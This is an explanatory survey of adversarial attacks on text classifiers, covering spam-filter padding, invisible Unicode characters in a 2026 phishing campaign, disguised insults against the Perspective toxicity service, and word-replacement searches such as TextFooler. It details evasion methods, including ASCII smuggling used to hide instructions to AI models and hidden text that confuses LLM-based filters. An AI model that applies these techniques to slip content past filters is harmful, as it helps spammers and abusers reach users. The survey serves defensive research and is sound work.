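| Feedback, any harmless words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, strongest harmless words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat once the spammer had feedback because its weights were more extreme. The strongest harmless word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to delivery under maximum entropy, compared with 13% under naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter in a way that discouraged large weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

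Whether 60,000 test messages are too many depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

### Whether retraining held

Lowd and Meek considered several defenses. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could replace the list with a paragraph from the internet that contains the same words. A filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose to mislead a spammer who is testing it, but the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. The wrong answers would also mean more mistakes on everyone's mail.

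Frequent retraining was the only repair they found effective. They disguised the spam in half of their test messages with words from lists of 1,000, added these messages to the training data with extra weight, and tried the same attack on the other half. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with the quicker word list and 87% less with the stronger one. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before any attack, and in most cases slightly more.

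This shows that a filter can learn to ignore a particular list of words. The experiment did not include a spammer who sends new test messages to the retrained filter and builds a new list, although the repeated game by Dalvi and colleagues suggests that spammers would do this. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

Retraining can also harm legitimate mail, because honest people use the same harmless words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which an attack on a filter's training data biased it towards calling messages spam, which increased its false positives. The researchers suggested ignoring common words, or moving the weight of any word that a spammer could easily guess towards zero. Either change leaves spammers fewer words to exploit, but also discards some information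 about ordinary mail.

### Padding that the reader never sees

In 2004 a spammer who added 100 words to an email usually had to consider how they would affect the reader. Email written in HTML, the language of web pages, largely removes this concern, because the sender can include text that the mail program does not show. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, adding a hidden word carries almost no penalty for the spammer, and the limit of 20 words disappears.

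Two companies that sell email security reported this kind of padding in 2026. Xakep, a Russian technology magazine, reports that Barracuda had found more than a million such phishing emails since April, disguised as mailings from shops. The senders added random neutral words and hid them by cropping the visible area of the message, moving the words off the screen, or setting the font size to zero. According to Barracuda, traditional filters mostly handle these emails well, because they remove hidden elements and react to large amounts of invisible text. Some newer tools built on large language models do worse, because they often receive the text and the HTML code as one stream and can't always distinguish visible text from hidden text.

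Sublime Security found longer pieces of hidden text. IT Brew reports that one phishing email contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel, both in a font too small to read. Lowd and Meek had predicted a similar trick, replacing a list of words with plausible prose. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, had seen a few dozen distinct examples in the week of the interview. He said of the tactic, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a case in which it would.

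These reports are good evidence that criminals try to evade filters by padding, but weak evidence that this works. Barracuda's count of a million covers only the emails it detected, not those it missed. Language models also don't add up fixed word weights as naive Bayes does, so padding may not affect them in the same way. To find out, a tester would have to run the same model on each phishing email with and without the hidden text and compare the results.

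### Why a program and a person can read different text

Padding leaves the suspicious words in place. Phishers can also break up those words for the filter while leaving them whole for the reader. This works because the classifier receives text as numbers, while a person sees shapes on a screen. Unicode, the standard that most software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point, and a font turns the code points into shapes. Some code points have no shape, and some different code points have the same shape.

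In the 2021 paper *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues studied how these changes can be used to attack language classifiers. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies similar attacks to computer code and divides them into the four families below. The examples show how each could disguise a word in a loan advertisement.

| Change | What the program receives | What the person sees |
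|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | "fun", a character with no shape, "ding" | funding |
| Look-alike character | "loan" with a Cyrillic "а" | loan |
| Deletion | "loax", a backspace character, "n" | loan, if the display obeys the backspace |
| Reordering | a right-to-left instruction, then "naol" | loan |

These changes disrupt string matching and tokenization before the classifier computes a score. A filter that searches for the exact string "funding" no longer finds it. A classifier that uses word pieces may have a token for "funding", but it now receives "fun", an odd character and "ding". *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which tested the method of Boucher and colleagues on fact-checking systems, explains that the altered characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model treats the word as unknown or splits it into the wrong pieces. The attacker needs only black-box access and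 can find the most damaging positions by trial and error. Visible misspellings disrupt tokens similarly, but a reader can spot them. An invisible character almost certainly preserves the label, because the reader sees the original message.

Criminals used zero-width characters to evade filters before researchers used them to test classifiers. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of attacks on commercial text-analysis services, reports that in late 2018 the security company Avanan found phishers putting these characters inside malicious web addresses to get past the protection in Microsoft's Office 365. The study identified 24 characters that an attacker could use this way.

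### Microsoft's account of the "funding" campaign

The most detailed recent report of real evasion is Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026). It describes a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to disguise words from email filters. The characters came from the Unicode Tags block, a set of invisible copies of ordinary letters and symbols that the Unicode standard originally provided for marking the language of a text. Security researchers had made the block well known by using it to hide instructions to AI models, a technique called ASCII smuggling.

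Microsoft (2026) had written a rule to look for such hidden instructions in email. The first version kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis include tag characters. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, the rule mostly found test messages from researchers and traces left by other security products. On 8 February 2026 it matched about 21,000 messages, and on 9 February more than 1.3 million. The messages Microsoft sampled offered business loans and credit. They contained no hidden instructions, only a single invisible character inside words such as "funding".

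The campaign ran on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, puts the campaign's volume at 1.2 to 2.37 million messages per weekday until about the middle of March, with the peak on 26 February. Volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May, although a few messages appeared in June. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that a chart caption in Microsoft's post puts the peak on 11 February. But the chart covers only about a week on either side of the campaign's start, so 11 February may just be the highest day in that period.

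About 96% of the matching mail came from throwaway domains with financial names, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. The senders relayed it through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing company, and benefited from that company's good reputation. ActiveCampaign said its moderation system gives messages with invisible characters the same verdict as the plain versions. The characters therefore would not fool the system, but it could still approve both versions, and the campaign did go out through the company's platform.

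Microsoft states that other layers of its protection flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. These layers check the reputation of the sender, the network address and the links, check whether the sender is who it claims to be, and include a machine-learning classifier for spam and phishing. The Next Web concludes that the evasion failed, which is a fair reading of the result for Microsoft's customers. If that rate held on the peak day, fewer than about 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages either got through or were flagged only because of the tag characters.

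We can learn less about the text classifier from this figure, because Microsoft doesn't give a separate result for each layer. The classifier may have recognised most of the messages, or it may have missed nearly all of them while reputation checks caught them. The wider campaign also ran before and after the phase with invisible characters, but Microsoft gives no detection rates for those periods, so we can't tell whether the characters helped the messages get through. Microsoft documented millions of attempts to create an adversarial example but didn't report how many succeeded.

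The phishers put the same character into a few obvious words, and Microsoft's account contains no sign that they computed gradients or ran an elaborate search. This crude method fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer simple tactics.

### Making the filter read what the recipient reads

Microsoft's main advice is to normalize text before analysing it, which means converting different encodings of the same visible text to one standard form. If a filter first strips tag characters and other invisible code points, "fun" and "ding" rejoin as "funding", and the keyword search and tokenizer work as usual. The standard Unicode normalization forms mostly merge different encodings of the same character, so developers normally need additional steps to remove invisible characters and replace look-alikes. For look-alikes, they can use the Unicode Consortium's tables of easily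 confused characters.

Normalization can also damage legitimate text. Removing tag characters would break the Welsh flag emoji, and replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble Russian. A filter can avoid this by normalizing a copy for analysis and delivering the original message. It should also record which invisible characters were present before removing them, because deleting them restores the disguised word but can discard evidence of abuse. Microsoft considers tag characters a strong sign of abuse because they are so rare in ordinary mail, except in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales.

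Stripping characters does not remove a romance novel hidden in a tiny font, because the novel contains only ordinary letters. To detect it, the filter has to determine what the message looks like. Microsoft's product can take a picture of the message and extract the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR), so the classifier receives roughly the text that the recipient sees. A large difference between that text and the raw source is also suspicious, because legitimate newsletters rarely need thousands of hidden words. Barracuda also recommends comparing visible and hidden content. Processing a picture of every message takes more computation than processing its text, which matters for a provider that handles millions of messages a day.

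Training on disguised messages is a less complete fix. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for text messages on some kinds of disguise and tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely to similar changes but left a large gap against look-alike characters. They got better results by combining several classifiers that split text into tokens in different ways, since a change that breaks up a word for one may leave it intact for another. The combination worked best when a minority of the classifiers was enough to flag a message, but this rule also produced more false positives, which are serious if the blocked message is a bank's login code.

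### A weak classifier inside a strong system

Salman and colleagues also tested three spam-filtering apps for phones, several commercial detection services and some freely available classifiers. Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam, and disguised spam got past all of them. These results can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 99%, because the two studies measured different things. Salman's team sent their messages from a newly registered SIM card with no history, so the apps could judge only the content. Microsoft counted a message as caught if any part of its system flagged it, including parts that don't examine the text.

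A system can be strong even if its text classifier is weak. Suppose disguised words get 40% of phishing mail past the classifier, and a reputation check misses 2%. If the two fail independently, only 0.8% gets past both. Phishers can weaken this protection by sending disguised messages through a respected marketing company, which can get the same message past both layers. If the reputation check then missed 50% of phishing mail, 20% would get past both, even with the same classifier.

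For this reason, Microsoft's figure can't be generalised to other mail providers. Microsoft calculated it from mail scanned by a product it sells. A smaller provider may receive the same messages without OCR, or without enough traffic to recognise 150 new domains on the day they appear. Microsoft says that filters vary and advises operators to test how their own handle these characters. No published figure shows how many messages reached inboxes elsewhere or how many people answered them. The senders kept using the characters for three months, which might mean that the trick worked against some providers, or only that continuing took no extra effort.

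A provider can test its own filters by sending the same phishing text to a test mailbox with and without the invisible characters. It would need to do this once with all its protections running, and once from a sender that the reputation checks accept. If the disguised version arrives only from the accepted sender, the text classifier is weak and the reputation checks are making up for it. A phisher who sends from an address with a good enough reputation could then get through.

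## Toxicity scoring of online comments

News sites and social platforms use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, and the people who write those comments want them to appear. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in February 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Researchers started testing disguised insults on it that month, and later researchers repeated some of the tests, so we can see which weaknesses Jigsaw repaired.

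### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled the training comments followed a looser rule, under which a comment could be marked toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away.

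The score is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, and it doesn't measure how severe the abuse is. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than most websites see. Suppose that a score $s$ is an accurate probability on that test set, and that a share $\pi$ of a website's comments are toxic. If the comments are otherwise similar, the probability that a comment with score $s$ is toxic on that website is

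$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $\pi = 0.05$, this is about 17%, so a website that deletes every comment scoring 0.8 might delete mostly legitimate ones.

The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb all built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that also used it to evaluate their models' output and filter training data. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Google itself advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation because its models made too many errors.

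Jigsaw is closing Perspective. The company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It gives lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool as one reason for the closure.

### The 2017 test

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and disguised the offensive words by hand. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, put a dot inside a word or put spaces between its letters. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the disguised ones between 2% and 20%. The score for "It's stupid and wrong", for example, fell from 89% to 17% when "stuipd" replaced "stupid".

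The researchers had only black-box access, but the website returned a score for every attempt. Publishers could also show commenters their scores as they typed, which would give an abusive user the same feedback. An edit that lowered the score of one phrase usually worked in others, so a user could build a list of disguised insults and reuse them without further testing.

Hosseini and colleagues edited nine phrases by hand, which is enough to show that adversarial examples existed but not how often such edits would work. They also found that Perspective resisted random misspellings of toxic words fairly well, so their edits may have worked better than ordinary typos would.

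They then added "not" to the same nine phrases, which reversed the meaning of most of them. The scores stayed between 65% and 84%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the edit changes the correct label but not the classifier's output. Perspective's scores seemed to depend more on the word "stupid" than on the meaning of the sentence.

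### Six edits against seven classifiers

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested disguises on a much larger scale. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two took short character sequences as input and had been trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. The other five took whole words as input and had been trained on collections of tweets.

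Gröndahl's team measured performance with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and $R$ is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. The team then applied six automatic edits to the hateful test texts, without checking which edits worked on which text. The table shows F1 scores for a character-based logistic regression model and a word-based neural network (an LSTM), before and after adversarial training. The two models had different training and test data, so the drop in each column matters more than the scores themselves.

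| Edit | Character model | After adversarial training | Word model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped within words | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10–50 common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
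| 10–50 words from non-hateful texts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The character models were more robust because a disguised word keeps some of its character sequences. "Idiiot" still contains "idi" and "iot", two of the three three-letter sequences in "idiot". A word model with no entry for "idiiot" treats it as an unknown word and loses the insult completely. But part of the difference may come from the data, since the character models were tested only on Wikipedia comments, which were about four times as long as the tweets.

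This result seems to contradict Pruthi and colleagues' finding that character models were more vulnerable to misspellings, but the two teams tested different attacks. Pruthi's team searched for the most damaging misspelling in each sentence, while Gröndahl's team made edits without searching, most of which changed many words at once. Character input therefore helps more against careless disguises than against an attacker who can test many versions.

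For adversarial training, the team added one altered copy of every training text with its correct label. This recovered most of the lost performance, except when the edit removed all the spaces. A word model treats a comment without spaces as one long word, which will probably never appear again. For character models, deleting the spaces from all texts during training and use made both space edits useless and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

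A spelling checker also helped against swapped letters, raising the LSTM's F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, but another word model's only from 0.23 to 0.43. The adversarial training results don't show how a retrained classifier would handle a new kind of edit, because each one was tested on the kind it had been trained on.

Adding words to a comment exploits the same weakness as padding spam. As a remedy, Gröndahl and colleagues suggested looking only for hateful material, for example with keyword lists. Such lists would resist padding, but a misspelling could defeat them, and they would flag people who quote an insult to object to it.

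The paper's title comes from an attack that removes all the spaces and adds the word "love". The attack reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for all five word models, while the character models still scored 0.52 and 0.55.

### Which repairs held

Gröndahl's team also sent the nine disguised phrases from 2017 back to Perspective. The phrases now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, and "It's stuipd and wrong" had risen from 0.17 to 0.82. Only one phrase scored below 0.40, the limit under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. Jigsaw had therefore largely fixed the known disguises within about eighteen months, but the newer "love" edit brought all nine phrases below that limit.

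*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Jigsaw model that needs no fixed vocabulary. The model takes text as bytes, and in plain English each letter is one byte. At every position it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to those scores, so it learns its own word pieces during training.

The researchers tested the model by randomly replacing letters with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". At every replacement rate from 10% to 50%, it separated toxic from harmless comments better than the existing Perspective model and two others, although all four got worse as the rate rose. After more training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the model had an 86% chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, the same as on clean text. An attacker who chose the substitutions instead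 of making them at random might fool the model more often.

In December 2021 Jigsaw launched a larger version of this model for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, although Jigsaw planned to move them later. The new model therefore can't be the reason the English phrases from 2017 scored higher in 2018.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also report that the 2017 disguises later got high scores, but they give no figures. Although the paper appeared in 2025, the tests probably predate the byte-based model, because its web references date from 2019 and it describes Perspective as a convolutional network.

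Their own experiment used 20,705 hateful tweets from 2014 and 2015. To find the word that contributed most to a tweet's score, they removed one word at a time and rescored the tweet with Perspective. A 20-word tweet takes 21 queries, and Jigsaw let them send 50 a second. They then disguised the most toxic words or changed the spaces throughout the tweet. The table gives the percentage of all tweets whose scores fell from above 0.66, which the paper counts as toxic, to a lower category.

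| Edit | Moved to a lower category | Including tweets that got no score |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped in the most toxic words | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Look-alike letters in the most toxic words | 57.2 | 73.2 |
| Underscores in place of spaces | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Spaces removed | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| Underscores and look-alike letters | 79.8 | 86.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 86.8% includes tweets that Perspective did not score because it failed to recognise the language. A website could hold such comments for a moderator, so they might not be published. The measure also favours the attacker, since it counts a drop from 0.67 to 0.65 as a success. To check that the changes preserved the label, Kahu and Ahuja relied on their classmates, who agreed that the examples in a presentation were still hateful.

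The first row suggests that Perspective handled the particular misspellings from 2017 better than misspellings in general. Swapping letters still moved nearly a third of the tweets out of the toxic category. Kahu and Ahuja proposed converting look-alike letters back, treating underscores as spaces and using a dictionary to split words that run together, but they didn't test these repairs.

Hartmann's team report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its documentation. A commenter who knew this might have got an insult past the filter without altering its wording, by putting a few harmless sentences before it.

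Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and users could not select an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labelled toxic. If an edit stops working, the cause might therefore be a repair or a general shift in the scores. Hartmann's team have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but researchers won't be able to test new disguises after the closure because that requires a working classifier.

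### Fixed tests of named abilities

The studies above start with abuse that a classifier catches and look for a version it misses. They rarely show whether the classifier handles negation or can tell an insult from a complaint about one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a fixed set of tests for such abilities. They chose 29 abilities to test after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and reviewing earlier research. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them.

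Five trained annotators labelled each text. The researchers removed texts on which too few annotators agreed, along with texts built from the same templates, which left 3,728. HateCheck covers hate speech, meaning abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group, which is narrower than toxicity. The table gives Perspective's accuracy on some of the tests.

| Content of the test | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
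|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | Hateful | 88.7 |
| Spaces between letters | Hateful | 74.0 |
| Numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 68.2 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 84.1 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6 |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 3.8 |

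The negation problem from 2017 remained. Perspective labelled only five of the 133 negated texts correctly, even though it now recognised most misspelled hate. *Not-in-Perspective*, which concentrates on negation, states that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 study. That claim is consistent with the HateCheck result, but not with the much higher scores that the old misspellings received in 2018.

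A fixed suite gives every classifier the same texts, so developers can compare models and see which abilities each one lacks. It also measures false positives, which a search for missed abuse does not. But the texts don't adapt to the classifier, so a good result is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case. If the same sentences appeared in all three spelling tests in the table, accuracy would be at most 68.2%, and probably lower, against an opponent who could choose among the three disguises for each sentence.

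A test suite covers only the problems its authors thought to include. After Jigsaw's 2022 paper, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote a different set of tests and found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language (*Critical Perspectives*, 2023).

### Scoring several versions of a comment

Spelling correction can't help when someone rewrites the whole sentence. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, a December 2025 paper, gives the example of a death threat reworded as "I would love to send you to heaven today". It also cites a 2023 experiment in which hateful messages written by language models got past a specialised classifier 90.7% of the time.

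The paper's defence relies on the fact that a disguised comment still has to carry its original meaning. A language model writes $N$ new versions of the comment with the same meaning, and the classifier scores all of them along with the original. In the simplest form, the final score is the average:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{n=0}^{N} p_n$$

Here $p_0$ is the score of the original comment. Suppose a disguised insult scores 0.30 and four rewritten versions score 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85. The average of all five scores is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the insult, even though the original text alone would have got through.

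The full system, ARHOCD, uses several classifiers and gives some predictions more weight than others. A classifier that gives similar scores to all versions of a text starts with a higher weight, and so does a version on which the classifiers agree. A small neural network then adjusts the weights. The system alternates between training the classifiers and this network, using adversarial examples for both but keeping their data separate. Separating the data is meant to keep the network from giving too much weight to classifiers that look robust only on texts they were trained on.

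The researchers tested ARHOCD on hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and reported better accuracy under attack and good resistance to different kinds of attack. The method depends on the language model preserving the abuse when it rewrites a comment. The researchers chose the open-source model LLaMA because many advanced models restrict their responses to potentially harmful text. The method needs several rewritten versions of each comment and many more classifier runs, which would be expensive for a large platform.

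Averaging only helps if the classifier handles most of the versions correctly. If it flags every sentence that mentions killing and a minority group, it will flag all five ways of saying that nobody should kill them. ARHOCD could therefore make the classifier less vulnerable to unusual wording without fixing the negation problem.

### Abuse that gets through and speech that gets removed

Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are abusive. Lowering the toxicity threshold to catch more disguised abuse might raise the share of abusive comments caught from 80% to 90% and the share of legitimate comments flagged from 3% to 8%. The site would catch 50 more abusive comments but wrongly flag 475 more legitimate ones.

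The false positives affect some groups of users more than others. Hartmann's team cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes such errors to the training data. Most training comments that named a race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model learned to treat the names themselves as signs of abuse.

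Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce it, but the problem did not fully disappear. Lees and colleagues found that the byte-based model did no better than chance at scoring toxic comments above harmless ones that contained certain Japanese and Korean words for "homosexual". The cause of the errors on African-American English is harder to identify. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether the errors come from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw.

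The same classifier can be too strict with some groups and miss abuse against them. Perspective often failed to detect hate that relied on background knowledge instead of openly hateful words. Hartmann's team also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so no single threshold could treat both comments fairly.

Some repairs for disguised abuse could increase false positives. Hosseini's team warned that a spelling checker might do this, for instance by changing an unfamiliar but harmless word into an insult. This may affect people who write in a dialect more often, since a checker built for standard English will recognise fewer of their words. A developer who adds a spelling checker or retrains on disguised insults needs to test the classifier on dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote abuse, as well as on misspelled hate. Fewer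 ready-made tests exist for languages other than English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

Better training data can't solve all of these cases, because a reclaimed slur and an attack may use exactly the same words and Perspective receives only the text. Hartmann's team argue that a successor should also use information about who is speaking, whom the comment addresses and what came before it. That would require the operator to collect more personal data about commenters and the people they target.

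## Word replacement and the dispute over its success rates

The disguises in the previous section changed how an insult looked. A word-replacement search instead swaps words for correctly spelled ones with a similar meaning, so a spelling checker has nothing to correct. Researchers usually test these searches on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, because the reviews are public and most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked the film. Few people have a reason to fool such a classifier, however.

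In 2019 the best-known word-replacement search changed a BERT classifier's answer on at least 85% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. A year later other researchers ran the same search with stricter rules on meaning and grammar, and it succeeded on fewer than 15%. Both studies attacked the same type of classifier, so the dispute is over which altered texts should count as successful attacks.

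### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search, called TextFooler. It has black-box access but needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. One of the paper's examples comes from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

TextFooler starts by ranking the words as Kahu and Ahuja did, by deleting each one in turn and rescoring the text. The importance of word $w_i$ in sentence $X$ is

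$$I(w_i) = F_y(X) - F_y(X \setminus w_i)$$

where $F_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$. Suppose the full sentence scores 0.95 for "negative" and the sentence without "contrived" scores 0.70. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the other label's score, which moves that word further up the ranking. It leaves out very common words such as "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

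TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 synonyms for it, using word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. It accepts only words whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical.) It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new version with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a separate model that converts a sentence into a vector. It rejects candidates that make the two versions too dissimilar.

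TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any flips the label, the search picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's score most and moves on to the next word. In the example, it replaced three words, and the classifier, an LSTM, labelled this version positive: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

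| Step | Queries for this 12-word sentence |
|---|---|
| Score the original | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn | 12 |
| Propose synonyms | 0 |
| Filter by part of speech | 0 |
| Filter by sentence similarity | 0 |
| Submit the surviving versions | up to 50 for each word tried |

Proposing and filtering replacements uses no queries because both steps run on the attacker's own computer. If TextFooler tried only the three words it replaced, it needed at most 163 queries. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, it averaged 126 queries against the LSTM and 166 against BERT.

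The similarity filter has a weakness even in this procedure. In the paper's pseudocode, the filter compares each candidate with the current version of the sentence, which may already contain replacements, so several small changes can add up to a large one.

### The original results

The table shows what TextFooler did to BERT classifiers in 2019. Each row covers a sample of 1,000 test texts.

| Texts | Average length in words | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after search (%) | Words replaced (%) | Queries per text |
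|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from how the attack chose which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on the single sentences fell only to 68.3%. The similarity filter made a smaller difference. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, which raised the attack success rate from about 87% to 93%.

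Two native English speakers labeled a mixture of original sentences and altered ones that had fooled the LSTM, to check whether the changes preserved meaning. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, and the judges rated the versions' similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. TextFooler seemed to fool BERT easily without changing what a review said.

### Replacements from a language model

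A list of synonyms takes no account of the surrounding sentence, so it may offer "broke" for "poor" in "the restaurant service was poor". BERT can make better suggestions because it was trained to fill in missing words. In 2020, two teams used it to attack classifiers built on BERT.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving the original word visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might suggest "dog", which is just as fluent but means something else. BERT proposes candidates for every position in one pass. On full-length film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, slightly lower than with TextFooler, and used 454 queries instead of 1,134. It also replaced fewer words, 4.4% compared with 6.1%. Some of the replacements are odd, such as "i inordinately recommend it" for "i highly recommend it".

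BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to suggest replacements, and it can also insert new words next to it. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", because both fit the sentence. To remove such suggestions, BAE filters them by part of speech and requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8. With replacements alone, BAE reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences to 44%, while TextFooler reduced it to 31%. When BAE could both replace a word and insert another beside it, accuracy fell to 19%.

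Both teams asked three people to label a sample of texts. In Li and colleagues' test, the majority label was correct for 91% of the original film reviews and 85% of the altered ones. They acknowledge that BERT sometimes produces antonyms or irrelevant words, though in sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove the antonyms. Depending on the dataset, Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators recognised the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of the texts in which BAE had only replaced words, and in 79% to 83% of the texts altered by TextFooler.

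Texts with both replacements and insertions had higher USE similarity scores than texts with replacements alone, but annotators recognised their original sentiment less often. A later method, CLARE (2021), also uses this kind of language model to generate its changes.

### A search that learns from its target

TextFooler and BERT-Attack use the same procedure on every classifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, instead train the attacker on the classifier it will attack, through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Their attacker is a copy of BERT in which only about 0.6 million of 109.5 million parameters can change. During training it replaces tokens at random positions and receives the reward

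$$r = \alpha \cdot (\text{drop in the correct label's score}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{USE similarity})$$

When it attacks a new text, it ranks the tokens by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, as TextFooler does, and changes at most three, with 40 candidate replacements for each.

The targets were BERT classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI and MNLI are standard collections of such sentence pairs. The "matched" pairs come from the same kinds of writing as the training data, and the "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds. The table shows accuracy after the search, with the average number of queries in brackets.

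| Sentence pairs | RL-ATTACK | Same attacker without training | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) |
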